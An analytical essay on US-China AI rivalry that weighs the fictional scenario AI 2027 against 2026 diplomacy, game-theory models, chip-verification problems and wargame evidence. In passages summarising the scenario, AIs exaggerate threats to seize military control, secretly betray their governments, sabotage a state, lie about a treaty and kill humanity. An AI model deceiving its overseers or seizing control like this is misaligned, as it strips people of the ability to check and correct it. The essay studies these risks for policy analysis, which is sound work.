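In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 persuades American commanders in 2028 that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, including the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that can resist them, and the commanders overcome their discomfort about taking people out of military decisions. China's AIs make the same case in Beijing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the related danger of an AI responsible for deterrence mistaking ambiguous signals for an attack and escalating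 faster than people can understand. Agent-5, however, exaggerates the threat deliberately to gain power, and the commanders no longer have an independent way to check its claims.

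## Offering a deal

Besides threatening war or trade retaliation, China can offer the United States something it wants, such as limits on Chinese AI, in return for an American slowdown or more chips. *AI 2027* includes three failed attempts at a deal while people still run the negotiations, one before the story splits into two endings and one in each ending. Its two treaties come later, when AIs negotiate. In reality, the two governments discussed AI several times in 2026, but the talks mostly covered accident warnings and military use rather than a slowdown.

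### The offers in *AI 2027*

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, DeepCent is two months behind in August 2027, and China expects the gap to widen because Washington has just tightened the chip controls. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that a country afraid of losing a race has an obvious interest in arms control. Chinese diplomats therefore approach their American counterparts, but no agreement follows.

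American officials have also considered a treaty. They ask whether both countries could halt research if someone found evidence that an AI had escaped control, and how each could check that the other had stopped. They have a partial answer to the second question, since large data centres are hard to hide and nuclear treaties offer a starting point. But they would rather extend the American lead, and the chip controls that make China want a treaty let them try to do that without China's consent.

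In the race ending, China tries again in November 2027. OpenBrain has kept using Agent-4 and is now three months ahead. China offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a pause, and the President replies, "Why stop when we are winning?" The United States doesn't control the AI that is winning, although he assumes it does, so a pause would have been worth more to him than anything China could offer.

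In the slowdown ending, the talks of December 2027 are more promising because the Americans have just discovered that their own AI was deceiving them. Experts think that with six months of all-out effort, the two countries could make it impossible for either to train or run a powerful AI without the other's permission. But the leaders distrust each other and don't want to lose face, and the talks end in stalemate.

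Six months is also a long time at this stage of the story, because both projects have progress multipliers of about 20. Each would do ten years' worth of ordinary algorithmic research before the inspection system was ready. To avoid that, they would have to stop first, build the system afterwards, and trust each other in the meantime.

Paul Triolo, the technology analyst who contributed to DigiChina's forum, doubts that real leaders would behave like this. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, he agrees with another critic, Jack Wiseman, that *AI 2027* assumes leaders will be "extremely cavalier" about the strategic balance. A real president might hesitate to dismiss an offer from a nuclear power that believed it was about to lose everything. Triolo worries more that a government could panic because it wrongly believed its rival was ahead.

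### Treaties that AIs negotiate

In the slowdown ending, the two countries reach a treaty in mid-2028. Each government relies on its own superintelligent adviser, and the two AIs talk to each other directly. The published agreement looks balanced. The AIs will jointly design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce the peace, and both countries will gradually switch to chips that reveal tampering.

China's leaders don't know that there is a second bargain behind this treaty. Their misaligned model, DeepCent-2, is weaker than the American AI and would probably lose a war, so it agrees to betray them in return for a share of the resources of deep space. In 2030 protests break out in China, the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and the Communist Party falls.

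The treaty in the race ending, signed in 2029, has similar terms, with a jointly designed AI replacing the American and Chinese ones. In this ending, though, both countries' AIs are misaligned. They reach a real compromise with each other but lie to people about the peace it will bring. Once the new AI controls both countries' systems, nobody can stop it, and it kills humanity the following year.

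Both treaties fail the people who sign them because, by the time the governments agree, they can no longer check the terms without help from the AIs that wrote them. Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still miss the betrayal, which lies in the goals of the system that enforces the treaty. The American public benefits from the 2028 treaty only because OpenBrain had already spent three months making its own AI trustworthy.

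People therefore probably have their last chance to negotiate and check a treaty themselves between August and December 2027. China becomes willing to bargain in August, when it realises how far behind it is. If China had made a serious offer in 2026, the two governments would have had over a year to work out inspections, but its leaders still hoped to catch up then.

### Whether a lead makes a deal more likely

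In its policy paper, Anthropic argues that the prospects for working with China on safety are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It says a lead is a prerequisite for favourable terms from authoritarian governments, and expects engagement to go better in the scenario where Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls. A country far behind has less to lose from limits and more to gain from access to the leader's safety research, and the leader has time for talks.

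In *AI 2027*, the growing American lead makes China more willing to make a deal, as Anthropic would expect, but it makes the United States less willing. Anthropic explains why China might accept American terms, but not why an American government that was far ahead would offer any.

Triolo thinks that denying China chips prevents cooperation altogether. He argues that no global safety rules can work without China's government and companies, and that the American controls have blocked progress towards such rules. He quotes supporters of the controls who hope to isolate adversaries until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", and thinks these supporters misunderstand how great powers behave. He thinks pressure is likely to lead to retaliation and greater secrecy, and perhaps action against Taiwan, before it leads to agreement.

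The three positions partly concern different kinds of deal. Anthropic mostly means discussions with Chinese experts about safety and governance, Kokotajlo and colleagues mean a pause in AI development, and Triolo means an international system of rules. China could accept the first under pressure and still refuse the inspectors that the other two would require. But the positions do make different predictions about what happens as the American lead grows:

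| Position | China | United States | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More willing to cooperate | Able to get better terms | China breaks off talks as it falls behind, or Washington loses interest |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Offers larger concessions | Less willing to accept them | Washington accepts a costly limit while it is far ahead |
| Triolo | Less trusting, more likely to retaliate | Less able to build common rules | China accepts inspections while strict controls remain |

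### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* is named after a standard problem in game theory, in which two players each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. The numbers below illustrate how this could apply to AI. Each cell gives the outcome's value to the United States and then to China. The dilemma depends only on how each country ranks the outcomes, so the exact values don't matter.

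| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, when both would get 3 by holding back.

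Cooperation can last if the two countries face the same choice repeatedly and each threatens to race permanently once the other cheats. Suppose they choose every month, and a government values next month at a fraction *d* of this month. A government that cheats gains 1 point that month (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later month (1 instead of 3). Holding back is the better choice if *d* is at least (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or one third, and most governments value next month more than that.

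But if a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the other, it might value racing alone at 10 instead of 4. The value of *d* required for cooperation then rises to (10 − 3) / (10 − 1), or about 0.78. A decisive lead would also end the game, and a government that expects the game to end soon has less reason to cooperate because it has little reason to worry about later punishment.

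Inspectors matter because punishment can't begin until somebody notices the cheating. If that takes *n* months, the cheat collects the higher payoff for *n* months, and *dⁿ* must meet the same threshold. With *d* at 0.9, inspectors have ten months to detect a violation when racing alone is worth 4, but only two months when it is worth 10.

Chip denial changes the payoffs when both countries race. If the United States expects to win, it might value the race at 3.5, which is more than it gets when both hold back. China's threat to race then does not deter the United States, however patient the American government is. China's payoff from the race might fall to 0.5, which would make almost any agreement attractive to Beijing. This is roughly the situation in November 2027, when China offers its concessions.

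Even then, both countries could do better with a deal than by racing. If China made concessions worth 1 point, the United States would get 4 points and China 2. The President could still reasonably refuse if he doubted that China would keep its promises once it had recovered. China would have to hand over something at once, or accept limits that the Americans could check, to make the offer convincing.

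The payoffs also change if governments come to fear the technology itself. If a rushed superintelligence would probably escape its makers' control, racing alone could be worth less than 3. Each country would then prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same, so the two would still need to reassure each other.

In RAND's "Corked Bottle" scenario, an AI accident prompts the halt. This is a more plausible route to a pause than American generosity towards a losing rival, because an accident could frighten both governments whichever was ahead. The accident would have to be recoverable but serious enough to change their plans, and both governments would have to learn what had happened. The warning signs in Agent-4 are a near miss of this kind. In one ending, OpenBrain slows down in response, but DeepCent carries on.

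### American and Chinese talks on AI

Chinese officials presented China as a partner on AI safety well before the 2026 talks. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Triolo attended a closed meeting where China introduced its AI Safety and Development Institute, a network of organisations that work on testing models and reducing risks such as fraud. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. The Trump administration was more interested in export controls and working closely with American developers, according to The Cairo Review.

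Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Ng lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two meetings. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before the Washington summit and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive, and as part of trade consultations.

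At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. It was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Trump had already written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interprets as continued opposition to limits. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a communication channel for serious incidents. But it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

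Two months later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the two governments named contacts, the warning system might still help in an emergency because officials would know whom to call, but it wouldn't oblige them to call.

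The day after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that people should always take part in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions.

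If both governments keep to Bessent's version, they will rule out some of what happens in *AI 2027*, where American commanders let Agent-5 take people out of military decisions. But neither has described how it could check the other's command systems. Either government could also technically keep the promise by having an officer approve whatever the AI recommends.

Neither leader proposed a slowdown. Trump has resisted calls for one, arguing that it would help China catch up, and in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi asked for human control and cooperation but did not publicly offer to limit how powerful Chinese models become. The day before the meeting, he praised the large number of Chinese AI models and start-ups and urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely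 on AI (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026). His statements suggest a government that wants both rules and growth, whereas the scenario's China, in November 2027, is ready to give up a great deal to stop a race it is losing.

### Whether chips were on the table

China often brings up the chip controls, and criticised them again around the September summit. Nothing in the public record suggests that Xi has offered limits on AI in return for more chips, or that Trump has asked for such limits. American officials said before the Shenzhen meeting that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention chips.

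Bessent said afterwards that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence. He added that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were many years behind. He also said that the new rule, which Washington had issued only four days earlier, had curtailed remote access. He gave no hint that China could raise the limit the United States had set for itself by cooperating on safety.

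The trade negotiations leave chips out as well. The Board of Trade, which the two leaders created to lower tariffs, covers about $30 billion of imports that both governments consider non-strategic, such as farm products and consumer goods. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade is much easier to settle than AI and chip controls, and that easy agreements could build trust for harder ones. Easy agreements could also let both leaders announce successes without ever reaching a deal on AI and chip controls.

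But Bessent handles both trade and AI with the Chinese, so the two governments could link the subjects quickly if their leaders wanted to. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before the tariff truce runs out. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip restrictions could test how far relations will improve.

Trading chips for safety would be awkward for both sides. American officials justify the controls partly by the danger of Chinese military AI, and extra chips would increase that danger even if Chinese labs tested their models better. Beijing would have to accept limits that would affect Chinese companies immediately, in return for supplies that a later American president could cut off. The offer would be more attractive if the chips came in stages and each delivery depended on an inspection.

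### What the talks suggest about leverage

The events of 2026 count against the strongest version of Triolo's argument, that denying China chips prevents any kind of agreement. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, but the two governments still agreed to a dialogue on AI later that month. In November, Washington restricted rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi still called for cooperation on safety. Joe Biden and Xi had also reached a limited agreement about AI and nuclear weapons in late 2024, two years after the first broad chip controls.

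However, none of these agreements required China to give up chips, let in inspectors or delay models. Triolo's argument applies most to commitments that depend on trust, and nobody has yet tested whether China would make one while the controls remain. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could likewise suspend the AI dialogue over chips.

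The talks began when Chinese models were only a few months behind, so Beijing will negotiate without a large American lead. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument, which is only that a large lead produces better results. If the November rule widens the gap to nine months, as Ahmed suggests it might, 2027 will provide a better test. A major concession from Beijing that year, such as letting outsiders test its strongest models, would support Anthropic's argument, while a Chinese withdrawal from the dialogue would support Triolo's.

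Trump refuses to slow down because he worries about China catching up, while the President in *AI 2027* refuses because he is winning. A lead of any size may therefore not be enough to produce a pause. American leaders would need another reason to stop, such as good evidence that their own AI was dangerous.

### What inspectors would need to know

A treaty limiting AI would need a count of each country's chips, a way to check what the chips were being used for, and a penalty for cheating. In December 2026, even the count would be hard. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by more than a million H100-equivalents, so China could omit that many from its declaration without anyone being able to prove it. The difference is over half of what the CDZ holds in February 2027. Chips hidden in small clusters would be poorly suited to training a leading model but could run many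 copies of one.

Chip denial makes China's chips easier to count in some ways. A smaller stock requires fewer inspectors, and a country short of chips can't spare many for a secret site. The November 2026 rule could also help, because licence applications could reveal how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad.

In other ways denial makes the count harder. When Washington banned the H20 in 2025, smuggling rose. A licensed H200 comes with an application and security conditions, but the owner of a smuggled chip has good reason to hide where it came from. The controls also encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, whose output foreigners can only estimate. American companies could build location tracking into the chips they export, but not into Huawei's. The best kind of denial for verification would therefore combine a strict limit on the number of chips with some legal sales under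 inspection, which is close to what licensing was supposed to achieve.

Counting chips would not be enough for long. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance continues to halve every eight months, a country could do as much with 500,000 chips in two years as it can now with 4 million. The limit would have to fall regularly, or inspectors would have to check how countries used their chips as well as how many they had. Checking use is far more intrusive, because a rival's experts would have to examine training runs that contain commercial and military secrets. DeepCent's refusal to show its model's weights to the Americans in 2028 is a believable example of how a government might react.

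The gap in compute would also complicate the terms. If both countries in *AI 2027* froze their stocks of chips in August 2027, China would be left with a permanent sevenfold disadvantage. If they agreed to equal limits at China's level, American companies would have to switch off six-sevenths of their chips. Stricter denial before a treaty would widen the difference between these two starting positions. Negotiators could avoid the problem by limiting the most dangerous activities, such as letting AI build its own successors, instead of total compute, but those activities are harder to see from outside.

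Denying China chips helps safety most if it gives the two governments time to solve these problems before AIs become too capable for people to check. It does harm if Washington treats its lead as a substitute for negotiating, as it does in the August 2027 section of AI 2027. The practical work could start now, whoever is ahead, and wouldn't require either government to give up chips. Experts could develop tamper-evident chips and inspection methods, and the two governments could agree on which AI incidents to report to each other.

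## What wargames add, and how far to trust any of this

In a written scenario, the same people decide what the US does and how China responds. A wargame can divide those decisions between players who have different goals and can't see each other's plans, so it might produce a response that a single author would miss or take for granted. This only works if someone plays China, and many games have no China player.

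### How Intelligence Rising works

The wargame Intelligence Rising includes a China team. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. Each turn covers about two years. In it, a team chooses two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among possible projects. It doesn't know what the others have chosen, and it can keep its own choices secret. A facilitator then settles all the actions at once, using dice and each team's budget and scores for diplomatic, military and cyber power.

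The players are working towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If two teams build it in the same turn, as often happens, each rolls separately to find out whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system means a bad ending for everybody.

### What the China teams did

Several responses from the written scenarios also came up in the wargames. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. The players running China and its tech company usually acted as one team and often planned their moves at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate. Late in the game, China often nationalised the company.

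Compute became a source of conflict in most games. In about a third of the most recent ones, it was the main reason for China's actions against Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized TSMC's factories. This set American companies back considerably, but AI development continued. In some games China restarted the factories and gained chips from them, which seems optimistic without ASML's help.

The side in second place, whether Chinese or American, often attacked near the end to stop the leader. Teams rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, at least one usually broke the agreement. No team delayed its final system over immediate safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Some players did pause before reaching the most advanced level of AI, and those games often ended better.

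In the games, players in the role of China's government tended to make safety a priority and took it at least as seriously as the American team did, whereas in *AI 2027* China's leaders adopt a quick fix for a misaligned model because they are unwilling to fall further behind. The Chinese team was also more consistent than the American one, partly because American elections kept disrupting earlier plans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to find a Chinese victory easier to accept, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

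### Results that the rules help to produce

The rules of Intelligence Rising encourage some of the game's most striking patterns, so a pattern that recurs over dozens of games may reflect those rules rather than how the world works.

| Pattern in the games | Rule or ruling that encourages it |
|---|---|
| China nationalises its AI company and the United States rarely does | An American attempt has to pass extra checks, which stand for opposition in Congress or the courts |
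| Companies move faster than governments can regulate them | The designers set the game up so that this happens unless governments act early |
| Teams steal each other's research | Cyber power is one of the few scores that the game tracks, and teams can act in secret |
| The runner-up attacks at the end | Teams have victory conditions, and the last turn leaves no time for later punishment |

None of these rules is unreasonable. Beijing probably could take over a company more easily than Washington could. But the designers built that belief into the rules before anyone played, so the games add little to the case that China would pool its chips. The attacks in the last turn are also weak evidence of what real governments would do, because players don't have to live with the consequences.

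The players' refusal to delay a finished system is stronger evidence, because the facilitators gave them the option to delay and many players already worried about AI safety. It is still limited evidence, because they made the decision at the end of an afternoon with nobody's life at risk.

Chip controls are not among the 12 recurring patterns that Gruetzemacher and colleagues list, but they did come up in a later game in Paris, described in TIME's *Beyond human control* (2025). The 12 players were former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

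The moderator's ruling about what chip denial does to China may well have been right, but it doesn't show people in China's position deciding to invade because they had lost their chips. Anyone who cites the game as evidence that chip controls lead to war is citing the moderator's opinion.

### Games in which only Washington plays

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, the organisers alone decide what China does. In each two-hour run, players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee and recommend a response to the president. By the autumn of 2025 the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven, who describes the purpose as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

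Two Moonshots, which was run six times, opens with news of a Chinese crash programme. Predd and colleagues found that players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI itself wanted to hold back Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those more worried about the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, and taking it in time would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The more decisive they thought that advantage would be, the more seriously they considered steps that could worsen a crisis with China.

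Nobody in Two Moonshots could respond on China's behalf. If the players had recommended a total ban on chip sales, they would not have learned whether China smuggled more, threatened Taiwan or asked for talks. Two Moonshots is therefore evidence only about American decisions, and even then the players were standing in for the people who would make them.

American chip policy changed direction several times between 2022 and 2026, and the split among RAND's players suggests one reason. Officials who read the same intelligence can want opposite policies because they disagree about whether AGI would be decisive and whether anyone could control it. An analyst predicting China's response would first have to guess which group will be in charge in Washington.

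### A careful China without enough chips

The AI Futures Project runs its own tabletop exercise, with players for the governments, the leading labs, the AI safety community and the AIs themselves. One version, "Optimal China", assumes that China's leaders are competent, take the risk of human extinction seriously and refuse to accept American dominance. The other human players behave roughly as the organisers expect their real counterparts would. A random draw determines whether the AIs' goals are aligned, misaligned or a mixture.

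According to one participant, the AIs won easily. China could put safety first and spend everything it had on closing the compute gap, but it had nothing to offer a United States that was ahead and not worried.

The same person had earlier played a game in which the American government was the cautious one. In that game, the two countries paused AI development and the humans won easily. The outcomes differed because of what each country could expect without a deal. In the later game, China proposed the pause, and the United States could expect to win the race without one. In the earlier game, the United States proposed it, and China expected to lose the race otherwise, so it was glad to accept almost any terms that gave it a share of the future. China did make a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

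The President in *AI 2027* turns down China's concessions for the same reason. The game gives the scenario some support, but less than an independent game would, because the same organisation produced both. Each result also comes from a single game. Kokotajlo thought the China players could have been bolder and pushed for a deal sooner, although the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. A version that began two years earlier might have ended differently.

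In the game, conventional missiles destroyed much of the world's stock of AI chips, which doesn't happen in *AI 2027*, and Taiwan became far more important. The forecast's figures imply that the world adds about 4 million H100-equivalents a month before August 2027, mostly from Taiwan, to a stock that reaches about 80 million. A month's production is then 5 per cent of the stock. If strikes destroyed three-quarters of the chips, it would be 20 per cent, and whoever controlled the factories could rebuild first. A blockade that would come too late in the original story could therefore decide the race after an exchange of strikes.

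### The White House exercise of 2022

The US government has held at least one exercise on the subject with real officials. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, brought several agencies together to work through how an AI race with China might go, including trade wars, armed conflict and perhaps the arrival of AGI.

The results are classified, so outsiders can't know what the officials expected China to do. Sullivan did say that the assumption in every scenario was that the export controls would continue, in an interview The Verge published in January 2026, *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part," he said of not foreseeing that Washington would relax them.

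His assumption was reasonable, since the first Trump administration had also restricted technology sales to China. Kokotajlo and colleagues made a similar mistake three years later, when they predicted steadily tighter controls and no H200 licences. Both groups misjudged their own government while trying to imagine a rival's behaviour. Exercises about chip denial usually treat the denial as fixed, because otherwise the players would have little to respond to. In reality, Nvidia spent much of 2025 persuading the President to change the policy.

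### What the numbers of games can and cannot show

No team delayed its final system in any of the forty-three games. If the games were independent trials, we could be 95 per cent confident that such teams do so less than about 7 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, a response that never came up in the six runs of Two Moonshots could still have a 39 per cent chance of coming up in the next.

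But the 43 games were not independent. Three people ran them, compared notes as they went, and later wrote the paper. They had completed a written record for only 17 games, so some of the lessons rely on memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose all of this.

A larger problem for judging chip controls is that no published series compares games with the controls to otherwise identical games without them. A Chinese invasion in a third of the games could therefore result from chip denial, the players' views of China, or a map centered on Taiwan.

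An organiser could run this comparison. Suppose China invades in a third of games with strict controls and a sixth of games without them. The organiser would need about 105 games of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. RAND has already run hundreds of simulations. For this comparison, it would need to use the same scenario throughout, have people play China, and keep the facilitators from deciding whether China invades.

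Even a clear result would show only that people like the players, when told to act for China, invade more often if they are denied chips. More games with the same kind of player would not establish whether China's leaders would do the same.

### Who plays China

Of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 6 elsewhere in Europe and 1 in Singapore. The other 8 were fully online. Many of the groups came through word of mouth, often from circles already interested in AI risk. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

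That background helps players understand the technology much more than it helps them understand the Chinese Communist Party. Facilitators noticed that many players were more comfortable in Western roles. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one, so they probably find it harder still to imagine how the Politburo would act.

The portrayals disagree about how careful China would be, which shows how little they can settle. Players in Intelligence Rising portrayed China as responsible, while *AI 2027* portrays it as reckless, even though the players and the scenario's writers move in overlapping circles and read many of the same books. Chinese labs have published few safety tests, which fits *AI 2027* better, but company testing is poor evidence of how a frightened government would act.

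Some organisers have tried replacing the human who plays China with an AI agent. In a Taiwan cyberwar game described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an agent trained on Chinese military doctrine played Beijing. The American team spread its defences across ordinary infrastructure and newer AI systems, while the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. Using such an agent may reduce the tendency of American players to portray China as thinking like America. But military doctrine covers how to fight, so it is little help in predicting how much Chinese leaders would pay for more Nvidia chips, or whether they would rather wait for Huawei's.

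The obvious remedy is to invite Chinese players, especially former officials and people from the labs. They might not speak freely, and they would still be guessing about Xi, though with closer knowledge than Western players have. A game in which they and a Western team each played China could show where the two teams differ.

### Detail and probability

A detailed story feels more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group gave higher odds, although any future with both events also includes the break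 in relations.

The same effect can make China's part in *AI 2027* seem more certain than it is. Suppose the story depends on five events: Beijing decides to pool its chips, the labs comply, spies steal a leading model, DeepCent quickly puts it to use, and Washington tightens the controls. If each has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 17 per cent chance. A reader who finds every step believable may still conclude that the whole story is probable.

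The scenario can still be useful, since any complete path through the next few years is unlikely, including the one that will happen. But a general claim deserves more confidence than a particular plot. It is very likely that China will try to steal important AI secrets, and far less likely that it will steal the weights of the best American model in February 2027, even if the writers chose the most plausible month they could.

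Writers can reduce the problem by describing several futures. After leaving government, Sullivan did this with Tal Feldman in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that was the background to PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026). The essay sets out eight possible worlds, based on three questions with two answers each: whether AI heads for superintelligence or levels off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Chip denial would have different effects in different worlds. For example, a shortage of chips would hold China back much less if breakthroughs are easy to copy.

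Eight worlds are harder to remember than one story, and nobody has dramatized them. ChinaTalk's method for its GLM 6 scenarios is a reasonable compromise. It told the stories in full and then had staff members put odds on them, so readers could see that the people who knew the stories best disagreed about how likely they were.

### Whether a scenario can help to bring itself about

Scenarios can also influence the people they describe. A RAND study quoted by the newsletter Import AI concludes that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect the first country to reach it to keep its lead. A scenario that convinces leaders of this could increase the danger it was written to prevent. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that belief in a decisive finish line already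 drives heavy spending and aggressive export controls in the United States.

It's hard to say how much any one scenario affects policy. Washington introduced the first broad controls two and a half years before *AI 2027* came out, and it licensed the H200 afterwards, whereas a reader frightened by the scenario would have tightened controls. Keeping leaders ignorant would also be risky, because a government that has never thought about powerful AI may be more likely to panic if it arrives quickly.

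Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* gives a limited view of how the scenario was received in China. Chinese websites began covering it within a day of its publication in April 2025. An article on Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream outlets, presented the timeline with every mention of China removed. One video blogger posted the first 46 minutes of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander, stopping before the part about the race with China. Writers on smaller sites were freer, and one who called the forecast science fiction went on to describe the model theft and the crisis over Taiwan.

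Readers on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had clearly seen the whole forecast, and their discussion drew about 155,000 views. Many objected to China's role as the villain and to the treatment of chip controls, and some suspected that the forecast was meant to influence American policy. Others dismissed it as "semi-science fiction". A few wanted Beijing to be tougher on the United States or to take Taiwan.

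People who worry about self-fulfilling scenarios have reactions like that last one in mind, but it came from anonymous commenters, not officials. Most other Chinese posts reached very few readers, and the *AI 2027* website stayed accessible in China even though the story includes the fall of the Communist Party. Censors may have thought it had too few readers to matter. Cautious editors may have left out the references to China, so the omission is weak evidence about what the leadership thinks. Officials could also have read the forecast in English without leaving a public trace.

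### Grading *AI 2027*

The best defence of a detailed scenario is that its assumptions are hard to hide. A warning that China will "respond forcefully" to chip controls is too vague to be proved wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues had to say how many chips China would have, where it would put them and when, so critics could see that the scenario left out rented chips and trade retaliation. Games can expose gaps too. After a participant in Intelligence Rising noticed that the game handled compute too crudely, the designers added a separate mechanism for it.

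Dates and numbers also let other people check a scenario's predictions. So far, *AI 2027* has predicted the size of China's chip stock well, but there is no public sign of the merger it expected among Chinese labs. Estimating a chip stock mostly means extending trends, while predicting a merger means predicting a decision by Xi. The scenario's most important claims about China also depend on predicting such decisions.

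The AI Futures Project has also graded its own predictions for 2025. In early 2026 it estimated that progress on the things it could measure had run at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace, and it considered most of its other predictions for the year to be on track. The team also said that when it published, 2027 was its single most likely year for AGI, and its members' median estimates were somewhat later. By November 2025 Kokotajlo's estimate was "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty.

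A slower pace would change China's position as well as the dates. If the story ran at 65 per cent of its original speed, the theft of February 2027 would move to early 2028 and the committee's vote to early 2029. SemiAnalysis forecasts that by then China's largest memory maker will have increased its production of high-bandwidth memory twentyfold. A Chinese leader choosing in 2029 between acting against Taiwan and waiting would therefore have a stronger reason to wait. However, the grading covers only 2025, and faster progress since then would bring the dates forward again.

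One of the story's claims about China can be checked within months, which is that a 2-gigawatt data centre will be running beside the Tianwan nuclear plant by February 2027. Commercial satellites could hardly miss it. If the site isn't there by then, the story will have been wrong about when Beijing would commit itself. Its defenders could still say the hawks needed more time, and only a much longer wait would be evidence against that.
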